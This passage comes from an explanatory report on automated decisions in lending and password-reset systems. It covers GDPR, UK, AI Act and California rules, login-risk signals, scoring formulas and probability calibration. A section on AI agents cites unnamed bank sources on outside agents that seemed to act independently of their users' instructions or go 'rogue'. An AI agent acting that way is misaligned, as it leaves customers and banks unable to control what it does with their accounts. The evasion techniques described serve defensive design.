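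Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The first lender could therefore comply without a clerk checking every refusal, provided its staff could monitor the system, reverse its decisions and stop it. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

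These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. This law is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. It took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which lists credit assessment among the delayed uses. The duties will apply to those uses from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to high-risk AI built into products from August 2, 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

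### California and Colorado

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology received final approval in September 2025, and the duties they impose begin on January 1, 2027, as Rijo reports. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and health care.

The regulations define human involvement more concretely than the GDPR does. A reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The second lender's clerks would not qualify because they analyse nothing beyond the recommendation. A business without qualifying reviewers must notify people before it uses the technology and explain its use on request. It must also let them opt out, although it can often offer an appeal to a qualified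 person instead. Much of this will not apply to some lenders, because California's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 also covers lending, and its main duties start the same day, so neither state's rules bind the two lenders yet.

### The two lenders compared

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Only ambiguous cases reach a clerk | A clerk accepts every recommendation in seconds |
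|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In force | Satisfied for escalated cases if the review is meaningful; automatic decisions need an exception and safeguards | Probably not satisfied by the clerk, so every decision needs an exception and safeguards |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | In force | Automatic decisions lawful with the four safeguards; stricter conditions for sensitive data | The same safeguards for every decision |
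| AI Act Article 14 | Applies to credit assessment from December 2, 2027 | Staff must be able to reverse decisions and stop the system | The clerk's power to override helps, but the design must also address automation bias |
| California's regulations | Duties begin January 1, 2027 | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal for automatic decisions | The same duties for every decision |

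The first lender can probably make its design lawful in both Britain and the EU by letting refused applicants ask a clerk for a review, though in the EU it must also justify relying on its exception. It will need more clerks than its count of ambiguous cases suggests, because some people whom the system correctly refused will also ask for a review. The refusal message should explain how to request one. In a Dutch authority survey published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land.

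The second lender has more to change, although its process looks more human. It can give its clerks enough time and evidence to reach their own view. If it doesn't, it should accept that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The clerks' clicks would then add cost without legal protection.

### Fraud checks and account recovery

Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to a system even if its purpose is to prevent fraud. The GDPR's preamble allows automated decisions that monitor fraud or keep a service secure and reliable, but only where EU or national law expressly authorises them. Without such a law, a company has to rely on contract or consent.

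In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, explains that even temporary blocks for suspected fraud counted as automated decisions. No human took part in them, and blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that these suspensions were usually brief and that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EU's board of privacy regulators (EDPB), Uber has appealed and no court had made a final decision as of October.

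If the fine stands, designers will have to treat some temporary holds as decisions. If someone earns a living through an account, freezing it as a precaution harms them before a person can investigate. A three-day delay to a small refund would probably not be serious enough to count.

It is less clear whether Article 22 covers a refused password reset. Evaluating a requester's location and behaviour fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, but Article 22 also requires that the refusal significantly affect the account's owner. An owner who can try again tomorrow with another proof of identity has lost little. Someone permanently locked out of the account they use to run a business has a much stronger claim to Article 22's protection, and the service should give that person a way to reach a human.

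Face recognition is subject to stricter rules because the GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely. If a significant decision depends on matching a selfie to a stored photograph, the service needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A service that relies on consent should offer people who decline another way to prove their identity.

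The UK Act bars solely automated significant decisions when an organisation processes the data on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", a category that includes preventing crime. A company that wants its fraud system to make such decisions alone would have to justify the processing on another basis. An ordinary company also cannot use the Act's crime-prevention exemption, which applies only to law-enforcement processing. That exemption lets some organisations withhold the safeguards to avoid prejudicing crime prevention, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

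Other laws restrict security systems less. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses excludes financial fraud detection from its credit category, and it also excludes biometric systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. Colorado excludes fraud prevention and identity verification, and California's list of significant decisions does not include access to an online account. The GDPR and its UK counterpart are therefore likely to matter most for account recovery.

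### Explaining a refusal

Under the GDPR, people subject to these automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted that phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A detailed description of every step is not enough either, according to the German privacy-law site datenschutz notizen, because the explanation must relate to the individual case.

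A lender could comply by telling an applicant that the system would have approved the loan if their monthly income had been, say, €300 higher. The same kind of explanation is risky in account recovery, because telling a requester that a connection from the owner's home city would have succeeded shows a thief how to get in.

Under the court's ruling on trade secrets, a company that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A service could use this procedure if its detection methods qualify as trade secrets. It could also tell the owner that the device and location did not match the account's history, and that a registered security key would have been enough to approve the reset, without revealing how much each signal counted. But the right to an explanation belongs to the account's owner, so the service must first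 confirm that the person asking is the owner, which it could not do when it refused the reset.

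## Reading device, location and timing signals

A service can tell an owner that a device and location did not match the account's history only if it keeps that history and compares each request with it. Researchers call this risk-based authentication. *Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack* (Unsel, Wiefling and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which 78% of 235 popular online services made no such comparison.

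Nearly all the published measurements concern logins, where the person has already typed the right password. Someone who asks for a reset has not, so the system has to rely more on device, location and timing. Genuine reset requests probably also look less familiar, because people often discover they have forgotten a password when they set up a new phone. Error rates are therefore likely to be higher for resets than login studies report.

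### What each signal shows

| Signal | What a match suggests | Effort needed to imitate it | Innocent reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address, network and country | The request comes from the owner's home, workplace or phone company | High for the exact address, moderate for the same network or country | Travel, a VPN, a new provider, an address the provider has reassigned |
| Browser and device details | The owner's usual software and hardware | Very low for the browser's description of itself, higher for a detailed fingerprint | A software update, a new phone, private browsing |
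| Login time | The owner's usual habits | The attacker must observe several logins | Shift work, a sleepless night, another time zone |
| Travel speed since the last login | One person could have made both logins | Low: wait, or connect through a place near the owner | A VPN, or a wrong entry in the location database |
| Round-trip time | The device is about as far away as its address implies | High: the attacker needs a device near the owner | A congested mobile network |

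An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection. A service can use it to look up the network, usually an internet provider or an employer, and an approximate location. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, recorded 247 features of the logins of 780 medical students over nearly two years and found that more than 200 were not worth collecting. The IP address was the only one good enough to use alone. Seven others helped when added to it, including the network, the hour and the round-trip time. The server measures all of these itself. Another 27 useful features came from the student's browser, and an attacker's software can send any values for those.

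The session cookie, a small file that the site leaves in the browser, separated owners from simulated attackers better than any other added feature. The researchers still advise against scoring it, because every cookie in the login history would count as valid forever, so a thief with an old stolen cookie would look like the owner.

Country is a much cruder signal. In *Who Are You?*, Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) checked LinkedIn logins against the countries in each member's history. The country matched for 96.3% of genuine logins and 1.0% of logins by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But it also matched for 93.3% of logins to accounts that thieves had taken over. That figure is partly an artefact, because LinkedIn already screened logins by country and the thieves in the sample had got past that screening.

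Evidence on timing is mixed. The student study found that weekday and hour improved detection slightly and caused few extra checks. Freeman and colleagues instead measured the time between logins, which was much the same for owners and attackers. A request at 4 a.m. is probably only weak evidence of an attack.

Services have responded very differently to the same change of IP address. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020), in *Is This Really You?*, built up login histories from Cologne at eight services and then changed the IP address. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn accepted logins from Frankfurt but required more proof of identity from farther away. GOG.com, a games shop, required it after a move of less than a kilometre. Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud never required it when only the IP address changed.

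### Travel speed and round-trip time

A service can calculate travel speed by dividing the distance between two logins by the time between them. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a dataset for studying security analysts, gives the example of logins from London and Moscow 30 minutes apart. The cities are about 2,500 km apart:

speed = 2,500 km ÷ 0.5 hours = 5,000 km/h

*Trackly* (2026), a system that scores logins by fixed rules, flags any two logins that would require travel faster than 1,000 km/h, a little faster than a commercial jet. The London and Moscow logins would require five times that speed, so one person did not travel between the cities to make them. But the speed doesn't show which login was the thief's, or whether there was a thief. The owner may have stayed in London and switched on a VPN that connects through Moscow.

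*Trackly* handles that case badly. It adds 0.4 points for impossible travel, 0.2 for a new country and 0.1 for a VPN, so the owner with the VPN scores 0.7. Detecting the VPN raises the score even though it is a good innocent explanation for the jump. Microsoft's login-monitoring product, Entra ID Protection, takes a better approach in one of its travel alerts. According to its documentation, the calculation ignores obvious VPNs and places that other people in the organisation regularly use. The alerts in *Cry Wolf* likewise give analysts the likelihood of a VPN and the number of successful logins from each city in the past day.

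The rule also fails when the gap between logins is long or very short. If a thief in Moscow waits two and a half hours after the owner's London login, the implied speed drops to the limit, and after another few minutes the rule no longer flags the login. Very short gaps cause false alarms. If a phone switches from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network and the location database places the new IP address 20 km away, a login one minute later implies a speed of 1,200 km/h. Designers should set a minimum distance as well as a maximum speed.

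Microsoft calculates both of its travel alerts offline, after the login, so they come too late to inform the original decision. They can still prompt a service to end a session or cancel a pending reset. Microsoft's check for unfamiliar devices and networks runs in real time.

Round-trip time can expose some false locations. The server sends a small message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip to a device 2,500 km away takes at least 25 milliseconds. A thief in Moscow who connects to a London server through a London VPN still has to answer from Moscow, and can add to the delay but can't reduce it below the minimum for that distance. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) describes more elaborate techniques for verifying a location despite VPNs and similar tools.

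In practice, normal variation in timing can easily hide a difference of 25 milliseconds. When the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor took measurements from mobile phones, the typical standard deviation within a country was 290 milliseconds. Telenor took only one reading per login, while the student study took five and kept the shortest, which removes much of the delay from congestion. Even then, a slow reply from a phone is weak evidence against its owner, but a very fast one is strong evidence that the phone is nearby.

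### From signals to a score

*Trackly*'s points are easy to follow, but somebody has to choose them. Freeman and colleagues derive the weight of each signal from login records instead. In the simplest version of their formula, with two signals:

risk score = [p(network) ÷ p(network | owner)] × [p(browser) ÷ p(browser | owner)] × [p(account | attack) ÷ p(account | genuine)]

Here p(network) is the share of all logins to the service that come from this network, and p(network | owner) is the share of this owner's past logins that do. The browser terms are defined the same way. The last bracket compares the account's share of attacks with its share of genuine logins.

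The formula is derived from Bayes' rule and gives the odds that a login is an attack, given its features. To make the odds computable, the researchers assume that an attacker's network and browser do not depend on which account is attacked. When they have no data on which addresses are abusive, they also assume that attackers use the same mix of networks and browsers as everyone else. A login is therefore more likely to be an attack if its network is common among all users but rare for the account's owner.

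If every account is equally likely to be attacked, the last bracket reduces to the average number of logins per account divided by this owner's number. Suppose the average is 10 and the owner has logged in 20 times, giving 0.5. (All the figures in this example are invented.) One evening the owner logs in at home. The home network accounts for 2% of all logins and 90% of the owner's, and the browser for 8% of all logins and 80% of the owner's:

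(0.02 ÷ 0.90) × (0.08 ÷ 0.80) × 0.5 ≈ 0.001

The next request comes from a phone and a foreign network that the owner has never used. The phone and the network each have a share of zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Smoothing prevents this by replacing each zero with a small probability.

Freeman and colleagues illustrate smoothing with nine past logins, each from a different address, three of them through one provider. The model adds one unseen address to those three and gives it 1/4 of the provider's share of logins. That share is 3/9, so a new address there gets a probability of 1/4 × 3/9 = 1/12. At a provider with only one past login, a new address gets 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18. The model therefore treats a new address as less unusual when the person has often used its provider.

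The assumed number of unseen addresses matters a great deal. In that example, an address in a new country also gets 1/18, only half the 1/9 given to an address the person has already used. The researchers thought the gap should be far wider, so they assumed many more unseen addresses at each level. At a 10% false alarm rate, this change raised the share of attacks their weighted model caught from 43% to 88%.

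Suppose smoothing gives the foreign network a probability of 0.1% for this owner and the new phone's browser 1%, while they account for 0.5% and 3% of all logins:

(0.005 ÷ 0.001) × (0.03 ÷ 0.01) × 0.5 = 7.5

That is 6,750 times the score of the evening at home. The score ranks the request as highly suspicious, but it does not mean that the odds of theft are 7.5 to 1. Multiplying the brackets assumes that the signals are independent, but a traveller who buys a new phone and a local SIM card changes both at once, so the formula counts one trip as two pieces of evidence. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the signals are related, since phone browsers appear more often on phone companies' networks, but found that the two still complemented each other.

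Their best model also learned the weight of each term from confirmed thefts. When it flagged 10% of genuine logins, it caught 95% of the botnet's attempts and 77% of the logins to compromised accounts. The country rule had flagged 3.7% of genuine logins and caught 6.7% of the logins to compromised accounts.

### What Telenor's logins showed

In the largest public test of the formula, *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022), Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues analysed Telenor data on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users between February 2020 and February 2021. They replayed the genuine logins in order and counted how often the system would have required a further check when set to stop a given share of attackers. They assumed that every attacker had the right password. The table gives the median results for account owners with 12 past logins.

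| Attacker | Share stopped | Further checks for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: connects from anywhere in the world | 99% | Every 6th login |
| VPN: appears to be in the owner's country and uses a popular browser | 99% | Every 4th login |
| Targeted: knows the owner's location, device and browser | 99% | Every 4th login |
| Very targeted: replays of 87 real takeovers | 78% | Every 6th login |
| The same 87 takeovers | 83% | 7 logins in 12 |

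The last two rows show how quickly the number of extra checks rises. Raising the detection rate from 78% to 83% catches 72 of the real takeovers instead of 68, but a typical owner then faces seven extra checks in 12 logins instead of two. To catch 90%, the system had to check the owner at every login.

The real takeovers were harder to catch than the simulated ones, probably because the simulated "targeted" attacker used addresses and browsers that were common among failed logins in Norway instead of copying each victim's own. The 87 real takeovers may also make the system look more effective than it is, since they include only those that Telenor's security team noticed. Any thief who resembled the owner closely enough to escape notice would be missing from the data.

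Wiefling and colleagues conclude that the method rarely asks for a further check. This is generous, because twelve past logins was far above the average of 3.8. At four past logins, stopping 99% of targeted attackers required a check at every second login. At the same 99% setting, daily users faced a check at about every fourth login, while people who used the service weekly or less faced one almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues attribute the difference to browsers and addresses changing between visits. The formula adds to the difference, because someone with two past logins at a service where the average is 10 gets a last bracket of 5, ten times that of the owner with 20.

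For comparison, a 99% setting at the medical students' site led to a check only every twelfth login, perhaps partly because the students logged in often and mostly lived in one city. Either figure could be badly wrong for another service's users.

About 97% of the identified attacks on Telenor's users came from outside the victim's country, so even a lenient setting would have stopped them. The remaining 3% still amounted to 58,000 incidents.

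No later public study seems to match this one in size, and newer figures measure other things. In *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, Makowski and Pöhn (2023) tested 14 accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook in late 2022. On public Wi-Fi, Google asked for more proof only from accounts that had required a phone number at sign-up. It let the others in, even if they had added a number later. Google also reacted on fewer accounts to instant "travel" abroad through a VPN than to trips with a realistic travel time, perhaps because the accounts had visited those countries in earlier tests. For extra proof, Amazon asked for a puzzle and the same password again, which would not delay a thief who had the password.

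*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports how often customers judged an AI system's alerts to be correct. They judged 81.0% of alerts correct for activity after a break-in and 72.9% for the break-in itself, when there is little context and an attack can look like a harmless unusual login. These percentages can't be compared with Telenor's figure, which is the share of attackers stopped. They do suggest that the first login remains the hardest moment to judge, even for a system that can read far more than an address and a browser.

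### When the context is a copy

In the invented example, a thief on the foreign network who copies the owner's usual browser details scores 5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25, far below 7.5. The owner also scores 0.25 when travelling with their usual phone. The service has recorded identical evidence for both, so no cut-off can separate them. If the thief also connects through the owner's home provider, the score drops to 0.001, the same as the owner's on an ordinary evening at home.

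Freeman and colleagues simulated this progression. When set to flag 10% of genuine logins, their model caught 99% of attackers who used IP addresses in the victim's country but not the victim's browser, and 74% of those who also copied the browser. Without LinkedIn's reputation scores, which rate how abusive each IP address has been, it caught only 19% of the second group.

The simulated thieves chose each IP address in proportion to how bad its reputation was. Real thieves can rent access to household connections, often through malware-infected devices, and these addresses may have no record of abuse. A service facing such thieves should expect results between 74% and 19%, and the reputation list will look more effective in testing than it is.

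Reputation data can also make a model worse. Wiefling and colleagues added counts of how often each address and browser had appeared in failed logins to the Telenor model. Owners then needed more checks for the same protection, because attackers chose popular browsers, which made owners who used those browsers look suspicious. The result probably differs from LinkedIn's mostly because LinkedIn had a mature reputation system, while the Telenor test used raw counts.

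Criminals also sell copies of victims' browser fingerprints along with access to infected machines. Wiefling and colleagues argue that a service can use round-trip time to catch thieves who only route their traffic through such a machine, since the reply still has to come from the thief's own computer. This would not help if the thief ran the browser on the infected machine itself, because the network, device and delay would all be the owner's. The service would then need proof that the machine alone cannot supply.

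A thief who gets in once by copying the owner's signals may find the next login easier, because systems of this kind add each accepted login to the account's history and begin to count the thief's network and browser as familiar. When a service returns a stolen account to its owner, it should delete the thief's logins from that history.

### Who bears the false alarms

False alarms fall mostly on people whose ordinary lives produce irregular records, such as travellers. Makowski and Pöhn found that putting in a SIM card from a different provider, as many people do abroad, was enough to make Google ask for more proof. Facebook responded to several of their foreign logins by blocking the account without giving a reason. The accounts were new and had invented identities, so established users may have fared better.

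Many people also share an address without knowing it. IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type, are scarce, so some providers put many customers behind one. Cloudflare's *One IP address, many users* reports that a single address can now represent hundreds or even thousands of people, and that acting against an address especially harms users in developing regions. According to slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025), these customers, unlike VPN users, did not choose to share an address and should not be punished for it.

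Because these users share an address, abuse by one person lowers its reputation for everyone. A shared address is also weaker evidence of who is connecting, so a thief who uses the same provider may look familiar. A neighbourhood like this can therefore have more false refusals and more false accepts at the same time. A stricter setting would reduce the false accepts but increase the false refusals.

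Fixed rules can be worse. *Trackly* adds 0.3 points when more than three accounts use one address within a short time, which would catch a large family or a public library. Wiefling and colleagues point to rural Myanmar, where staff in mobile phone shops set up online accounts for their customers. A designer unfamiliar with this practice could mistake dozens of new accounts from one connection for fraud.

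Microsoft turns off its check for unfamiliar logins for at least five days while it learns a new user's habits, and may do so again after a long period of inactivity. This spares new and returning users repeated false alarms but leaves them less protected. For a password reset, a service could treat a short login history as missing evidence and rely on another proof of identity.

### AI agents that log in for customers

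All these signals rest on the assumption that people log in to their own accounts, which fails when an AI agent logs in for a customer. Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, October 2026) that large US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a password. Most banks' rules require people to log in themselves, so a customer can authorise a login that the bank prohibits.

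Device, location and timing signals can lead the bank to suspect a legitimate agent or trust one that is making a mistake. An agent running in a data centre has an unfamiliar network and browser, so it looks like a thief even though the customer sent it. An agent running on the customer's own laptop matches the customer's history, even if it has misunderstood its instructions or followed someone else's. The signals can help the bank establish whose device made the request, but they provide very little evidence of whether the customer wanted the payment.

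The banks' own accounts suggest they can't yet tell these cases apart. One executive told Mills the bank struggled to distinguish one agent from another, or to tell whether an agent had permission or had gone rogue. Some banks had also tracked agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. These reports come from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Morgan Stanley has nevertheless begun blocking outside agents, according to Mills's sources, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them.

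To block agents, banks must first detect them, which they find difficult. Blocking may also encourage agents to look more human, which would make the signals less reliable for everybody. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, much as they already do for budgeting apps. If an agent has its own read-only credential, the bank no longer has to guess what it is dealing with, and the agent cannot move money even if it misbehaves.

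A separate credential for agents would also protect the login history. Suppose a customer's agent logs in every morning from a large cloud provider using the customer's password. Within a few weeks, most of the account's recorded logins come from that provider, so a login by a thief who rents a server there looks familiar. The bank should record agents' logins separately and exclude them when it judges whether a person's request looks familiar.

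### The privacy cost of a login history

A login history shows roughly where somebody was, on which device and at what hour, sometimes for years. It could reveal a new home address or a regular night away to someone who means them harm, so a system that keeps this history to protect people also gives attackers a reason to steal it.

Deleting old entries helps, but it somewhat reduces security or convenience. Wiefling and colleagues repeated their tests on the Telenor data with one, three, six and 12 months of history. Three months was enough against attackers who connect from anywhere in the world. When the system was set to stop at least 99% of targeted attackers, keeping less than six months of history meant that even daily users faced a check at almost every login. They recommend six to 12 months for a service like Telenor's. They always kept at least one login per user, since otherwise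 people who visit rarely would have no history.

A service can also store less about each login. The formula only checks whether two addresses are the same, so it works equally well on scrambled values. Telenor recorded the network and approximate location, then replaced each address with a hash, a code computed from the address and a long secret value. Without the secret, a computer could hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses of the older type (IPv4) and look up the match.

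A service may even be able to delete the IP address once it has derived the network and country from it at login. In a test on the Telenor logins that included a round-trip time, the system kept the network and country but replaced the address with that time, rounded to five milliseconds. It separated simulated attackers from owners almost as well. Targeted attackers scored on average 68 times as high as owners, compared with 70 times when the system used the address.

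## Turning a risk score into a probability that can be relied on

The unknown phone on a foreign network scored 7.5, and the owner's evening login at home scored 0.001. The service can use these scores to rank requests for examination, and the ranking would stay the same if every score were multiplied by 1,000. But to choose between granting the foreign request, asking for more proof and calling a reviewer, the service needs the probability that the request is a theft, and a score of 7.5 could correspond to 1% or 90%. A designer who has only a ranking can send the most suspicious 5% of requests to reviewers, but the service will then escalate the same share on a day with no attacks as during a mass theft.

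### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Suppose thieves make one in every 10,000 logins, and a detector flags 99% of their logins and 1% of genuine ones. Out of a million logins, 100 are takeovers, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine logins. The chance that a flagged login is an attack is therefore:

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. At that false alarm rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% would lower the share of real alarms only to 58%. Whether staff can believe an alarm therefore depends far more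 on the false alarm rate than on how many attacks the detector misses. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them.

An alarm is more likely to be correct where attacks are more common. If thieves made one in 200 password resets, about a third of the alarms from a detector with the same two rates would be correct. A service therefore can't use a probability calculated for logins to judge password resets.

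The meaning of the 7.5 also depends on the base rate. The formula, as Wiefling and colleagues write it, has no term for how common attacks are across the whole service. If one login in 10,000 is an attack, the odds before looking at any signal are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying those odds by 7.5 gives a chance of about 1 in 1,300 that the request is an attack, even though it looked highly suspicious.

### Measuring calibration

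For a yes-or-no question, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, define perfect calibration as:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every p

Here X is the evidence about a request, f(X) is the system's estimate of the probability that the request is genuine, and Y is 1 if it is genuine and 0 if not. Nobody can check this for every possible p with a limited number of past cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) therefore groups cases with similar estimates and compares each group's average estimate with the actual outcomes. The table does this for 1,000 invented reset requests.

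| Estimate that the request is genuine | Requests | Actually genuine | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 99% | 500 | 490 | 98% | 0.01 | 0.005 |

A reliability diagram plots the first column along the bottom and the observed share up the side. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. Here the lowest estimate is too low and the other three are too high.

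The expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the last column, 0.055. Because it is an average, it can hide the errors that matter most. The 99% row contributes least to the ECE, but ten of its 500 requests came from thieves, when the estimates implied five, and the service would probably grant these resets automatically. The ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups.

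The Brier score is the average of (estimate − outcome)² across individual requests, so it doesn't require sorting them into groups. The outcome is 1 for a genuine request and 0 for a thief's. A genuine request rated 90% adds 0.01 to the total, and a thief's request rated 90% adds 0.81. The Brier score for the table is 0.109.

Suppose the service now gives every request the same estimate, 81%, which is the overall share of genuine requests. The ECE falls to zero, but the Brier score rises to 0.154 because the system can no longer tell one request from another. Designers need both measures, since the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a model can have a better Brier score and worse calibration if it is much better at separating the two outcomes.

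### Three ways to repair the estimates

Common methods for correcting a risk score learn a conversion from the model's raw output to a probability. They need past requests that the model did not train on and whose true outcomes the service knows. A model does better on its training cases than on new ones, so a conversion learned from the training cases would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1. True outcomes are hard to get because a service often never learns who made a request it refused.

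Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

probability of attack = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

Here z is the raw output, such as the natural logarithm of the risk score. An engineer runs the unchanged model on the held-out requests and uses a program to find the values of a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Suppose that for resets a is 0.8 and b is −5. The foreign request has a z of about 2, so the curve gives it a 3% chance of being an attack. A request with a risk score of 0.001 would have a chance well below 1 in 10,000. The negative b accounts for the rarity of attacks. A value of a below 1 moderates extreme scores, which helps when the formula has counted one trip abroad as two pieces of evidence.

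Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it can work with a small sample. But it assumes that an S-shaped curve fits, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, this can be a problem when one outcome is much rarer than the other, as account theft is.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of attack. It sorts the held-out requests by score and fits a series of steps that never goes down, choosing the one with the smallest total squared error. Suppose three neighbouring bands of 100 requests, in order of rising score, contain two, five and three attacks. The third band can't have a lower probability than the second, so the method merges them and gives both 4%. Requests on the same step get the same probability, so their ranking by score is lost.

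According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 cases. On smaller samples it can overfit, which means fitting patterns that arose by chance. For account theft, the number of attacks in the sample also matters, because at one attack per 10,000 logins, a sample of 1,000 logins would usually contain none.

Temperature scaling suits models that choose among several answers. Such a model gives each answer a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, T, before that conversion. The engineer again chooses T using held-out cases. With two possible answers, a T of 2 lowers a confidence of 95% to 81%. Temperature scaling never changes which answer is ranked first. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, for two answers this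 is Platt scaling without b. A 50% estimate therefore stays at 50% whatever T is, so temperature scaling can't properly correct a model trained on equal numbers of thieves and owners when real thieves are rare.

Guo and colleagues compared recalibration methods on a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. Temperature scaling cut the network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. An extended form of Platt scaling, with about 10,000 adjustable parameters, overfitted the held-out images and so raised the error to 25.5%. The network is old, but a service with few confirmed thefts still risks overfitting.

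### Right overall, wrong for some customers

All these repairs turn equal scores into equal probabilities, whoever made the request. Suppose the system rates 1,000 reset requests 90% likely to be genuine, and 900 of them are. The estimate is right overall but could still be wrong for every group:

| Group | Requests | Genuine | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established customers at home | 700 | 651 | 93% |
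| Travellers | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| New customers | 150 | 102 | 68% |

The system is too suspicious of travellers and far too trusting of requests on new accounts.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, build groups into the definition. In their notation, a function Φ assigns each request x to a group, and a system is calibrated for that grouping if:

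estimate for x = P(genuine | Φ(x))

If Φ puts every request in one group, the system can satisfy the definition by giving each request the overall average, like the 81% above. If Φ puts each distinct combination of evidence in its own group, the system must give the best estimate the evidence allows. Calibration usually means something between these extremes, with requests grouped by the system's own confidence. A vendor's claim that its product is "calibrated" therefore means little unless the vendor says which groups it used.

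Multicalibration requires calibration for many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as new customers and travellers. In the version Tax and colleagues use, an analyst averages the difference between outcome and estimate for each range of estimates within each group. Each average, weighted by how many cases it covers, must be close to zero.

A method from Meta trains small decision trees to find where the risk estimates are wrong, using the customer's features and the model's current estimate. Correcting the estimates for one group can make those for another less accurate, so the method repeats the process until the error on held-out data stops falling. Designers choose the features, such as country or account age, but don't have to list the groups.

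On 11 public datasets, the method reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56.1%. Isotonic regression had the best overall calibration but reduced multicalibration error by only 9.6%. Meta also tested the method on 27 models in live use that already had Platt scaling, and it did better on 24. The gains ranged from 4% on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers to 93% on one with 3.2 million records, so a small service should expect less. In a separate set of Meta's models, some got worse. In a sample of these, the researchers mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data, such as drawing the two from different populations.

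A model that is well calibrated for groups may still poorly estimate the likely loss from a single decision. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to estimate that loss for a weak image classifier. Calculating it from another model's probabilities gave an average error as low as 0.28, while training models directly on past losses gave 1.09 at best. But applying a temperature correction to the best probabilities raised the error to 1.71. A correction that helps on average should therefore also be tested on individual cases.

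Human reviewers create a harder problem because they may know things the system doesn't, such as a customer's voice or what was said in yesterday's call. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the component that chooses between the system and the person must be calibrated finely enough to find the cases where each does better. If the person's advantage comes from information the system never receives, even perfect calibration won't let the component find all those cases.

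### Uncertainty that more evidence could remove

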